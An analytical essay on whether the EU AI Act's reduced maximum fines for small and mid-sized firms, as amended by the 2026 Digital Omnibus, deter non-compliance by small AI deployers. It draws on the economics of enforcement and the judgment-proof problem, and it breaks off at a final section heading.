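# Will Proportionate Penalties Deter Small Deployers of Capable AI Models?

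## What fines a small business using AI can face

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was the first comprehensive AI law. It bans a short list of practices, places heavy requirements on "high-risk" systems such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, requires disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes, and leaves most other uses alone. National regulators, which the Act calls market surveillance authorities, enforce most of it. They can warn a firm, order it to change or stop what it is doing, and fine it.

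The maximum fine is a fixed sum or a share of the firm's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. EU lawmakers widened this relief for small firms in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744). Regulators catch only some of the firms that break a rule, so a firm facing a small fine may find it cheaper to ignore the rule than to follow it. How serious this risk is depends first on the size of the fines, which duties carry them, and when those duties take effect.

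### Deployers, providers and size classes

Article 3 of the Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains both definitions in full.

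The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, counts even freelancers as deployers, along with anyone who regularly makes money from using AI. The Act covers someone who sells deepfakes every week, but not someone who makes one for fun and posts it on social media. When employees use an AI system, their company is the deployer, and it stays responsible when it brings in contractors to run the system.

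A small business can also become a provider without meaning to. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the consolidated text of the provision, lists three acts that turn a deployer into the provider of a high-risk system:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
- making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose;
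- changing the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

The third is the one a small business is most likely to trigger by accident. Suppose a four-person recruitment agency sets up a general chatbot to rank CVs. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so the agency now has a provider's obligations, including technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment. The chatbot's maker is no longer the provider of that particular system and must normally give the agency documentation and technical access. It doesn't have to if it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system, so the agency could have all of the obligations and no right to help. Becoming a provider raises the agency's compliance costs but not its maximum fine, because breaches of provider and deployer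 duties fall in the same penalty tier.

A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. A small mid-cap exceeds those limits but has fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet under a corresponding limit, according to Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. The SME test also counts the staff and turnover of linked companies, so a ten-person subsidiary of a multinational does not qualify.

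### Three tiers and two ways of reading them

The amended Article 99 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99* prints beside the old text, sets three tiers of fines. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year for engaging in a banned practice; €15 million or 3% for breaching one of a list of other duties, including deployers' duties; and €7.5 million or 1% for giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Large firms face the higher figure in each pair. Under Article 99(6), SMEs face the lower one in all three tiers. Under the new Article 99(6a), small mid-caps face the lower one only in the second and third tiers, so a small mid-cap that engages in a banned practice faces the same maximum as a large firm.

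| Firm (turnover last year) | Banned practice | Breach of a listed duty | Misleading an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME, none | €0 if read literally | €0 if read literally | €0 if read literally |
| SME, €2 million | €140,000 | €60,000 | €20,000 |
| Small mid-cap, €100 million | €35 million | €3 million | €1 million |
| Large firm, €2 billion | €140 million | €60 million | €20 million |

A firm with €2 million in turnover faces the same percentages as one with €2 billion. Article 99(6) spares the smaller firm the fixed sum, which at €15 million would be seven and a half times its annual turnover. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum only above a turnover of €500 million in the first two tiers and €750 million in the third. Hardly any company with under 250 staff comes near that, so the fixed sums almost never apply to SMEs.

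The relief also makes maximum fines jump when a firm outgrows its size category. An SME with €50 million in turnover faces at most €3.5 million for a banned practice, but if it grows slightly and becomes a small mid-cap, the maximum rises to €35 million. Its maximum fine for breaching a listed duty now stays at about €1.5 million, whereas before July 2026 it would have jumped to €15 million. Lawmakers moved that jump to the point where a firm stops being a small mid-cap. At €150 million in turnover, the maximum then rises from €4.5 million to €15 million.

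These are ceilings, and the actual fine may be far lower. Article 99(7) directs authorities to weigh, among other things, the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, the firm's size and market share, whether it acted intentionally, whether it cooperated or reported itself, and any money it made or saved by the breach. Such gains can raise a fine, but never above the ceiling, even if the firm saved more than that by breaking the rule. However, the ceiling applies to each fine and Article 99 sets no overall cap, so a firm with several separate breaches could face several fines. Member States must also consider the "economic viability" of SMEs and small mid-caps when they impose penalties.

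The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a separate maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that others build on. The SME relief does not apply to these fines because it covers only those "referred to in this Article", meaning Article 99. A small company that trains and releases its own general-purpose model could therefore face a much higher maximum fine than one that only uses somebody else's.

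### The firm with no turnover

Read literally, Article 99(6) sets a maximum fine of zero for an SME that had no turnover in the preceding financial year. The article caps the fine at a fixed amount or a percentage of that year's turnover, such as 7 per cent, whichever is lower. An ordinary start-up could be in this position. If it launched in January and has taken in half a million euros by November, its maximum fine would still be zero because it had no turnover last year.

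The official texts closest to the question do not settle how fines apply to small firms using capable AI models. Article 99 does not mention such firms, before or after the amendment, and neither do the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which give the lawmakers' reasons for extending the small-firm rules. The European Commission page on transparency duties mentions only that regulators can take proportionality into account for SMEs and small mid-caps. It quotes the €15 million and 3% figures without explaining that the lower one is the cap for small firms, so a sole trader who relied on it would get the maximum wrong.

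A regulator who wanted to fine a firm with no turnover would have two arguments. The first is that where no preceding financial year exists, there is no percentage to compare, so only the fixed sum applies. This works for a company in its first year but poorly for one whose accounts show zero turnover. The second, broader argument is that Article 99(1) requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", which a ceiling of zero cannot be. Both arguments are weakened by the ordinary principle that courts read punitive provisions narrowly. The EU's SME definition lets a new company estimate its figures in good faith until it has approved accounts, and a regulator might borrow that method, but the definition is meant to decide who counts as an SME, not how much an SME can be fined. For a firm whose accounts show zero turnover, the literal reading, which sets the ceiling at zero,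 looks stronger until a court rules otherwise.

### Which duties carry these fines, and when

The fining rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The duties they enforce take effect in stages, and the Omnibus delayed the stage that would have mattered most to small deployers.

| What the deployer must do or avoid | Article | Binding from |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the eight original banned practices | 5 | 2 February 2025 |
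| Disclose deepfakes, certain AI-written text, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Not make non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material | 5 | 2 December 2026 |
| Oversee, monitor and log high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring, credit and education | 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for high-risk systems that are, or form safety parts of, regulated products | 26 | 2 August 2028 |

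The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists the original eight bans: harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting crime from a person's profile alone, scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, reading emotions at work or in schools, sorting people by biometrics to infer traits such as race or religion, and live facial recognition by police in public spaces. Few small businesses will run a social scoring scheme. They are more likely to break the law by using software that infers call-centre staff's emotions from their voices, which is banned unless the purpose is medical or safety-related.

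The two bans added in 2026 cover AI that generates or manipulates realistic intimate or sexual depictions of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and AI that generates or manipulates child sexual abuse material. The Commission counts them as a single ninth prohibition in its overview, but they are separate in the legal text. A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to produce such material, or if that output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. According to the recitals, neither accidental generation nor lawful use of a poorly safeguarded system counts. A design studio whose image tool once produces a nude by mistake therefore does not break the rule, but the operator of a "nudification" service does and may also face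 criminal charges.

The rules in the European Commission's *Article 50* have applied to deployers too since August 2026. Deployers must tell people when an emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system is operating on them. They must disclose deepfakes, with lighter requirements for evidently artistic or satirical work. They must also label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. An invisible watermark from the software maker does not satisfy the deepfake rule, because viewers must be able to see or hear the disclosure without special tools. Providers must notify people that they are interacting with a chatbot and mark generated output in machine-readable form. A shop that commissions a chatbot and runs it under its own brand may well be the provider, since "putting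 into service" includes supply for one's own use. The grace period for marking the output of older systems ended on 2 December 2026.

Article 26, the main list of deployer duties, will apply to high-risk hiring tools from December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Lawmakers said they delayed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. A small firm that uses such a tool will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to someone competent, check that the data it feeds in is relevant and representative, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell workers before using the system on them. It must also tell people when the system helps make decisions about them, report serious incidents, and suspend use if the system appears dangerous.

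Another exemption may matter even more. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. This exemption does not cover systems meant for public authorities. The grace period applies to a type and model of system, not to individual copies. A recruiter using an older tool could stay outside Article 26 for years, as long as the vendor makes no significant change to its design. It is hard to guess how often tools will stay exempt when vendors update them every few weeks.

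Article 99's list omits some deployer duties. One is the duty to support staff in learning about AI (Article 4), which has been in force since February 2025 and was softened by the Omnibus. Another is the fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27), which some deployers must carry out before using a high-risk system, for example to score borrowers. Fines for breaching these duties depend on the penalties each Member State writes into its own law.

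### Powers that do not depend on turnover

A low cap on fines does not limit the other measures authorities can take. Article 99(1) allows for warnings and non-monetary measures. Article 79 is more important. It requires a national authority that finds a system dangerous and non-compliant to make the operator correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not act, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. "Recall" in the Act includes disabling a system that deployers already use, so a small business could lose a tool because of its supplier's breach. Data protection authorities have a comparable power under Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They can ban the processing of personal data, which would in effect shut down most AI tools that handle customers or staff.

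The effect of a stop order varies greatly between firms. A hairdresser told to stop using a booking assistant can go back to taking bookings by phone, but a start-up with a single product may have to close. A stop order is therefore the most serious threat to a firm with no turnover, which has little to fear from a fine but may have raised money on the strength of one system. However, an order mostly affects future business, so the firm keeps what it earned before the regulator intervened.

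The Omnibus expanded the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's AI enforcement body. The Office can now inspect premises, order firms to open their systems to examination, accept binding commitments, and publish its decisions with the names of the firms concerned. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, or roughly €274 a day for a firm with €2 million a year. If it finds a firm in breach, it can reclaim the entire cost of its investigation. That charge is not linked to turnover or capped for small firms, so for a tiny company it could exceed the fine.

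Most small deployers will never deal with the AI Office, though. The Office has exclusive jurisdiction over systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems in very large online platforms and search engines. That jurisdiction covers a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. A bakery or law practice using a commercial chatbot answers to its national authority.

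### GDPR and American law

The GDPR has no lower ceiling for small firms. Article 83 sets the maximum at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for some breaches and €20 million or 4% for others, whichever is higher. A firm with €2 million in turnover therefore has a theoretical maximum of €20 million, ten times its turnover. Its maximum under the AI Act for failing to label a deepfake is €60,000. Authorities must still keep each GDPR fine proportionate, and they weigh much the same factors as under the AI Act, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what a small firm would pay.

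A small business that belongs to a larger group can face a higher maximum fine. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-383/23 that the maximum data protection fine depends on the turnover of the whole economic group, not only that of the company at fault. *Die Geldbuße im Datenschutz* (Rost, 2025), a talk by a German state's data protection commissioner on whether fines are a calculable factor, included the ruling on its agenda.

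Small deployers that handle personal data face greater legal exposure under the GDPR than under the AI Act. Both laws can apply to the same conduct, since the AI Act leaves data protection law in place. The recruitment agency with the CV-ranking chatbot, for example, processes personal data on every applicant. If it doesn't properly inform applicants about that processing, it already risks a fine in the GDPR's higher tier, a year before Article 26 of the AI Act applies.

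The American state laws that get the most attention hardly concern small deployers, because they aren't written for businesses that merely use a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that train models above a very high computing threshold and have annual revenue over $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

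Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, reduced small businesses' duties rather than their fines. It placed duties on deployers that use AI in consequential decisions such as hiring and lending, but excused those with fewer than 50 employees from some of the paperwork under certain conditions. Violations fell under the state's consumer protection penalties of up to $20,000 each. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and talks about a rewrite continued after that, so the 2024 wording shows the approach but may not match current law.

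### The case for lower ceilings

Supporters argue that compliance takes about as long in a firm of five as in a firm of five hundred, because somebody has to read the law, work out whether a tool is high-risk, write the procedures and train the person who oversees it. The European Commission ran a public consultation, a call for evidence and a dedicated SME panel before it proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. The final text also describes small mid-caps as facing administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs, and aims to avoid a sudden change of regime when a company grows. In *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), ACT, a trade association of small app developers, hopes that many of its members will grow past the SME limits, and expects that to happen well before they can afford the compliance staff and systems of a big platform.

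This argument supports lighter duties better than it supports lower fines, because lighter duties make compliance cheaper and so give a firm more reason to comply, while lower fines weaken that incentive. The Omnibus did lighten duties, with a simplified documentation form and quality management scaled to the size of the provider.

One argument for lower fines on small firms is that a penalty of several million euros would close most firms of ten people, harming employees, customers and creditors who had no part in the breach. It would also remove a competitor to large companies, which can treat the same sum as an expense. On this view, a fixed maximum set for multinationals deters a tiny firm no more than a much smaller fine that would already ruin it.

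Regulators also misread facts, and the rules they apply are new. In 2026 the lawmakers rewrote the definition of a "safety component", conceding that the original was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems were high-risk. A company can break a rule like that in good faith, and a regulator can find a breach that a court later overturns. A small company may go out of business before its appeal is decided, while a large one can survive the wait.

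Article 99(7) already requires authorities to consider a company's size, so critics can argue that a separate ceiling only limits what authorities can do in the worst cases. Supporters can answer that a ceiling lets owners and lenders know the maximum fine in advance, while discretion spread over 27 countries does not. That answer is reasonable for duties with unclear boundaries, such as deciding whether a change to a system counts as substantial. It is much weaker for banned practices, and weakest for the 2026 bans, which a deployer can break only on purpose. Lawmakers accepted that distinction for small mid-caps, which they kept on the full €35 million, but not for SMEs. As a result, a five-person company that sells nudified pictures and turned over €2 million last year faces an AI Act fine of at most €140,000.

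## The economic theory of when breaking the rules pays

Whether a maximum fine of €140,000 deters a seller of nudified pictures depends on how much the business earns and how likely a regulator is to catch it. Economists have analysed such choices since 1968, when Gary Becker of the University of Chicago proposed treating crime as an ordinary economic decision. His article *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. On this view, offenders have the same motives as everybody else but face different costs and benefits. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and white-collar offences as well as burglary.

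### The break-even probability

Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where p is the detection probability, F is the fine, Y is the income from the offence, and U is the value the offender puts on a given sum of money. For a firm that is indifferent to risk, and so cares only about averages, this comes to Y − p × F. A firm that ignores a rule gains the compliance cost it avoids, c, so it comes out ahead when c is greater than p × F, the expected fine. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives the same condition for a firm facing random inspections, which complies only if c is no greater than p × F. Dividing both sides by F gives the break-even probability, c / F.

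Suppose a firm with a turnover of €2 million and assets of €300,000 would have to spend €10,000 a year to follow a rule. The break-even probability then depends on how much the firm can lose.

| What the firm can lose | Amount | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| The capped fine, 3% of turnover | €60,000 | 16.7% (1 in 6) |
| The capped fine, plus €100,000 from an order to stop using the system | €160,000 | 6.25% (1 in 16) |
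| Everything it owns | €300,000 | 3.3% (1 in 30) |
| The fixed sum of €15 million | €15 million | 0.07% (1 in 1,500) |

The cap lowers the most this firm can lose fivefold, from €300,000 to €60,000. The maximum fine falls 250-fold, from €15 million to €60,000, but the firm could never pay €15 million. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, limit the fine to the offender's wealth for this reason. The cap therefore changes this firm's decision only if the detection probability lies between 3.3% and 16.7%. Below that range the firm breaks the rule with or without the cap, and above it the firm complies either way. The cap makes no difference to a consultancy that rents its office and owns €40,000 of equipment, because its wealth is already below the capped fine.

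A stop order that costs the firm €100,000 in lost business, on top of any fine, narrows the range in which the cap matters to between 2.5% and 6.25%. GDPR can remove the cap's effect altogether, because its €20 million maximum fine leaves the firm's assets as the only limit. That happens only if the same conduct also breaks data protection law and the data protection authority acts on it.

These figures assume the highest possible fine. If the authority usually fines such a firm €20,000, the break-even probability rises to 50%. If it usually fines €6,000, breaking the rule pays even when the firm is certain to get caught, unless the firm stands to lose something besides the fine. But much compliance spending happens only once. If €10,000 keeps the firm compliant for five years, the yearly cost is €2,000 and the break-even probability at the cap falls to 3.3%. And because Article 99 caps each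 fine separately, a firm that saves €10,000 by committing two breaches could face two fines of €60,000, which halves the break-even probability to 8.3%.

Regulators weaken deterrence when they clear guilty firms or fine innocent ones. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a dictionary entry on the economics of enforcement, explain that the first mistake lowers the expected fine for breaking the rule and the second reduces the benefit of obeying it. Suppose an authority wrongly clears 20% of the rule-breakers it investigates and wrongly fines 10% of the compliant firms. Compliance then saves a firm only 70% of the expected fine, and the break-even probability rises from 16.7% to 23.8%. Vague rules, such as the AI Act's test for a "substantial modification", make both mistakes more likely.

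### Higher fines in place of inspections

Becker's best-known result is that a government can deter risk-neutral firms at the lowest cost with very few inspections and enormous fines. Inspectors cost money, but raising a fine costs almost nothing because the payment only moves money from the offender to the state. A government can therefore halve its inspections, double its fines and deter exactly as many firms for less money, and it can keep repeating this step. Becker thought this could explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly while catching so few offenders.

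Polinsky and Shavell restate the result with an upper limit on the fine. If the fine is below the limit, the government can save money by raising it and inspecting less, so the best fine is the limit itself. At the limit, the government can only increase deterrence by catching more offenders. It should stop somewhat short of full deterrence, because the last few offenders it would deter gain almost as much as they harm others, so deterring them costs more than it is worth.

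A cap on fines brings that limit much closer. Suppose a country has 10,000 firms like the one in the example, and every inspection of a rule-breaker ends in the maximum fine. If each firm could pay €15 million, about seven inspections a year would make compliance cheaper than breaking the rules. If each firm can lose at most €300,000, it takes 333 inspections. At the €60,000 cap it takes 1,667, or one firm in six every year. A legislature that cuts the maximum fine to a fifth must therefore pay for five times as many inspections to keep the same deterrence, and the AI Act's cap came with no commitment to fund them.

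### Firms that cannot pay and firms nobody finds

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people and firms that can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. In the model, an injurer chooses how much to spend on care, x, which lowers the probability of an accident, a(x). If an accident would cause harm h, society does best when x + a(x) × h is as small as possible. A risk-neutral injurer with assets y, smaller than h, minimises x + a(x) × y instead, and so spends too little on care.

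Suppose a €10,000 precaution would cut the yearly chance of causing €3 million of harm from 1% to 0.5%. It reduces expected harm by €15,000, so it is worth taking. But a firm with only €300,000 doesn't take it, even if the firm is liable for all the harm it causes. The firm can lose at most €300,000, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only €1,500.

The result is less severe if the firm owes nothing when it has taken proper care, as under the ordinary negligence rule. A firm with €1.2 million would then take the same precaution, because spending €10,000 on care removes an expected bill of €12,000 (1% of €1.2 million). Under strict liability, where the firm pays for every accident however careful it was, the precaution would save only €6,000, so the firm would skip it. AI Act fines resemble the negligence rule, since a firm that follows the Act pays no fine. However, the firm with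 €300,000 skips the precaution under both rules, because its expected bill is only €3,000 even under the negligence rule.

Shavell's second finding is that a firm that won't have to pay for all the harm it causes may enter a line of work whose harm exceeds its benefits. Large companies can exploit this by putting risky work in a subsidiary that owns little. Such a subsidiary doesn't get the AI Act's lower ceiling on fines for small firms, but a maximum of €15 million adds little deterrence if the regulator can collect only from the subsidiary.

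A firm can also escape payment because nobody finds it. J. S. Summers analysed this "disappearing defendant" case in 1983, and economists long treated it as the same problem as being judgment-proof. But *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) shows that a low chance of being found cuts every liability by the same proportion, while limited assets cap how much a firm can pay.

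If victims trace a firm with ample money one time in ten, it pays €40,000 on average for harm of €400,000 and €400,000 for harm of €4 million, so it still has a reason to keep the harm small. A firm with only €300,000 that victims always trace loses €300,000 in both cases, so it has no reason to prevent the larger harm once the smaller one would bankrupt it. Such a firm, if it were a recruiter, would have little reason to limit how many applicants a tool can reject before a person checks the results, because that precaution reduces the size of the harm more than its likelihood.

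Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also distinguish between a penalty ceiling that comes from a firm's limited assets and one set by law. A firm with €300,000 that spends €10,000 on care has only €290,000 left to lose. This makes care slightly cheaper for the firm and can sometimes lead it to take too much. The AI Act's ceiling does not have this effect because a statutory cap does not shrink when the firm spends more.

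Raising a fine tenfold makes up for a one-in-ten chance of detection only if the firm can pay the larger fine. Many small deployers are both hard to detect and short of money. If the detection probability is 10%, the example firm's expected loss is at most €30,000, whatever the law's nominal maximum, and the AI Act's cap reduces this to €6,000.

Firms can also make themselves harder to catch. Heyes shows that more frequent inspections and higher penalties can lead firms to invest so much in hiding their breaches that the harm grows, while more thorough inspections push them towards openness. In that case, it is better to inspect fewer firms more carefully. Hiding the use of AI can be very easy, since an employee who uses a chatbot through a private account leaves no record on the company's systems.

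### Fines tied to turnover and the size of the harm

In Polinsky and Shavell's account, the ideal fine is h / p, where h is the harm and p is the probability that the regulator catches the offender. The expected fine then equals the harm, so a firm breaks the rule only when it gains more than others lose. Jeremy Bentham had the same idea in 1789. The formula does not include turnover, and three invented cases with a 5% detection probability show how far a turnover-based ceiling can be from the ideal fine.

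| Firm and breach | Harm | Ideal fine | AI Act ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 million turnover, unlabelled deepfake advert | €5,000 | €100,000 | €60,000 |
| €2 million turnover, badly supervised hiring tool | €500,000 | €10 million | €60,000 |
| €2 billion turnover, unlabelled deepfake advert | €5,000 | €100,000 | €60 million |

The small firm with the hiring tool faces an expected fine of at most €3,000 for half a million euros of harm. The large firm's maximum fine is far too high for its advert, but this is a minor problem because the authority can impose a lower one. The authority cannot fine the small firm more than the cap. Even without the cap, the small firm could not pay €10 million, so its assets would limit the fine.

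A ceiling on fines also removes what economists call marginal deterrence, the incentive for a firm already breaking a rule to do less damage. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a polluter choosing between a small and a large discharge into a river. If both carry the same fine, the fine gives the polluter no reason to choose the smaller one. Similarly, once a firm has incurred the maximum fine of €60,000, the fine gives it no reason to limit further damage, unless that damage counts as a separate breach with its own fine.

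There are good reasons not to base fines on harm alone. The harm done by an unfair hiring tool, for example, may be unknown. The AI Act punishes acts, such as failing to supervise a system. Polinsky and Shavell note that fines for risky acts can be lower than payments for actual harm, which is an important advantage when firms have little money. If poor supervision carries a 1% chance of €3 million in harm, the expected harm is €30,000. The €60,000 ceiling would then be high enough if authorities caught half of all offenders, but if they caught only 5%, the fine would have to be €600,000.

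Turnover is also a fair guide to harm in many trades, because a company that sells more usually affects more people. Capable AI weakens that link, since two people with a good model can send convincing messages to as many strangers as a large company can.

The formula assumes that the offender's gain counts as a benefit to society. Polinsky and Shavell note that some economists reject this for some offences. The aim is then to deter everybody, so the fine must exceed the gain divided by the probability of detection. If the seller of nudified pictures makes €200,000 a year in profit and pays the maximum €140,000 every year, it still keeps €60,000, so fines alone can't deter a business like that. Under the theory, the state should raise the fine until the offender has nothing left to pay, then add prison if the harm is serious enough. The AI Act caps the fine well below that point, so deterrence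 has to come from criminal law or from an order to shut the service down.

### Shavell's remedies

In 1986 Shavell suggested that combining several partial solutions to the judgment-proof problem would probably work best. One is for regulators to require precautions before the activity starts. A firm's poverty then matters less, because it must take the precautions before it earns anything. But regulators have to know which precautions to require. Regulation also doesn't make the firm pay for the harm that remains after it has complied, so too many firms may still enter the business.

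The AI Act is mostly regulation of this type, but it requires few checks in advance. Deployers need no permission to start using a high-risk system. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, providers assess their own systems without an outside body. If no one checks a system before it goes live, compliance depends on fines and the probability of detection, as it does for any other rule.

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2005), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, argue that even a modest rule can help if victims can also sue. Imagine that the firm with €300,000 can choose between three levels of care, and that it escapes liability only at the highest:

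- No care costs nothing and leaves a 3% chance of a ruinous lawsuit, for an expected cost of €9,000.
- Basic care costs €4,000 and leaves a 2.5% chance, for a total of €11,500.
- Full care costs €10,000 and removes the liability.

Left alone, the firm takes no care. If a regulator requires at least basic care, the firm must choose between basic care at €11,500 and full care at €10,000, so it chooses full care. The rule works because it removes the option of taking no care, which was the only one cheaper than full care. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci add that the regulator need not enforce the rule fully, since the threat of lawsuits provides some of the deterrence. That threat is weaker for AI, because people whom an algorithm has turned down for a job often don't know it and so will not sue.

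Another remedy is to require firms to hold minimum assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that this keeps out the firms with the weakest reasons to be careful, but also some that would do more good than harm. A chemical plant whose accidents cost $100,000 a year on average might be well worth running, yet a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude any owner with less. The best requirement is therefore always lower than the full harm. An asset requirement for small deployers would bar many sole traders from using AI for purposes such as hiring and lending, which goes against the aim of helping small firms adopt it.

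Compulsory insurance lets poorer firms operate but makes them pay for more of the risk they create. In Shavell's example, someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000, although the expected harm is $10,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, a fairly priced policy costs $5,000. Few people in that position would buy it voluntarily, because much of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

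Insurance improves care only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. In the same example, a precaution that reduces the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $100 to the uninsured person and $500 to the insured one, whose premium falls. If the insurer can't see the precaution, the policy makes the customer less careful, and a minimum asset rule may work better. An insurer could check whether a recruiter keeps logs and has named a supervisor for its hiring tool, but it would struggle to tell whether the supervisor ever disagrees with the tool. Insurance also mainly helps with claims for damages. It is a poor tool for fines because, as Shavell notes, contracts covering conduct against public policy may be void.

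The law can also extend liability to a richer party with some control over the firm, such as a parent company or business partner. In AI, this would often be the company that supplies the model. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can monitor a deployer and cut it off. The publisher of an open-weight model can do neither once someone has downloaded the model, so making the publisher liable would do less to change the deployer's behavior.

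### Reasons to comply when the fine is too low

Many firms follow environmental rules even though inspections are rare and the expected fine is lower than the cost of compliance. Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988, which Cason and Gangadharan (2006) describe and test in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups. It rarely inspects firms in the first group and fines them lightly. If it catches one breaking the rules, it moves that firm to the second group, which has more inspections and higher fines. A firm in the second group that passes an inspection has a chance of returning to the first. That chance is a reward for compliance that the usual comparison of the expected fine with the cost of compliance leaves out.

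The example firm shows how this could work under the AI Act's cap. Suppose a regulator inspects 4% of ordinary firms a year. It only warns the rule-breakers it catches, but puts them on a watch list. Each year it inspects 12% of the firms on the list, fines rule-breakers €60,000 and removes firms that pass. The expected fine on the list is €7,200, which is less than the €10,000 cost of complying. A firm that values next year's money at 90% of this year's would still comply while on the list, because the chance of getting off it is worth about €4,400. That reduces the net cost of complying to about €5,600, which is less than the expected fine.

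In the long run, a quarter of all firms are on the list and comply, while the regulator inspects 6% of firms a year. If it chose that 6% at random, the expected fine would be €3,600 and nobody would comply. Targeting is an improvement, but three quarters of firms still ignore the rule because the worst that can happen to them is being put on the list.

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who chose whether to comply over a series of rounds and kept part of what they earned. In the version closest to Harrington's idea, complying cost 200 units and the expected fine in the strict group was 150. The model predicts that nobody complies in the lenient group and everybody does in the strict one. Compliance was higher in the strict group, as predicted, but the gap was smaller, with 11% complying in the lenient group and 63% in the strict one.

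Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, criticises Harrington for assuming that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, and shows that Harrington's result may not hold without those assumptions. Small deployers range from a shop with a chatbot to a lender that scores borrowers. *Regulatory dealing* suggests that compliance in the United States may also be high because the Environmental Protection Agency overlooks some breaches in return for better behaviour elsewhere. That requires a firm with several things to bargain over, which a business with one AI tool does not have. Both theories also require a regulator that knows which firms to watch.

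Lost reputation and lost customers enter the same formula as fines because they add to what the firm can lose. If a published breach would cost the example firm €60,000 in lost profit on top of the €60,000 fine, the break-even probability halves to 8.3%. A little-known local firm may lose much less than a well-known brand. Customers can have a stronger effect if they check before they buy. If a bank asks a recruiter for proof of compliance before signing a contract, the chance of discovery is close to 100%, and a contract worth more than €10,000 in profit is enough to justify the cost of complying. These checks protect people only in trades where customers have a reason to care about compliance, and buyers of fake nude pictures do not.

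A common objection to the simple formula is that the owner of a small firm may be risk-averse, fearing a large loss more than the averages imply. The effect depends heavily on the size of the loss. For an owner whose only wealth is the firm's €300,000, and who is hurt equally by equal percentage losses, a possible €60,000 fine makes compliance worthwhile at a detection probability of 15.2%, barely lower than the simple formula's 16.7%. If the owner could lose €290,000, risk aversion lowers the required probability from 3.4% to 1.0%. Fear of ruin can therefore make up for a low chance of being caught, but the cap removes most of the danger of ruin. A higher ceiling would restore that fear but would sometimes ruin a firm, which is why Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best fine for risk-averse people may be well below the maximum.

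Becker was less sure that offenders dislike risk. Studies of serious crimes in the United States found that raising the chance of conviction reduced offences more than raising the punishment, and in Becker's model this means the offenders enjoy risk. Those studies covered robbers and burglars, and small deployers such as hairdressers and accountants may well be more cautious.

### What compliance with the AI Act costs

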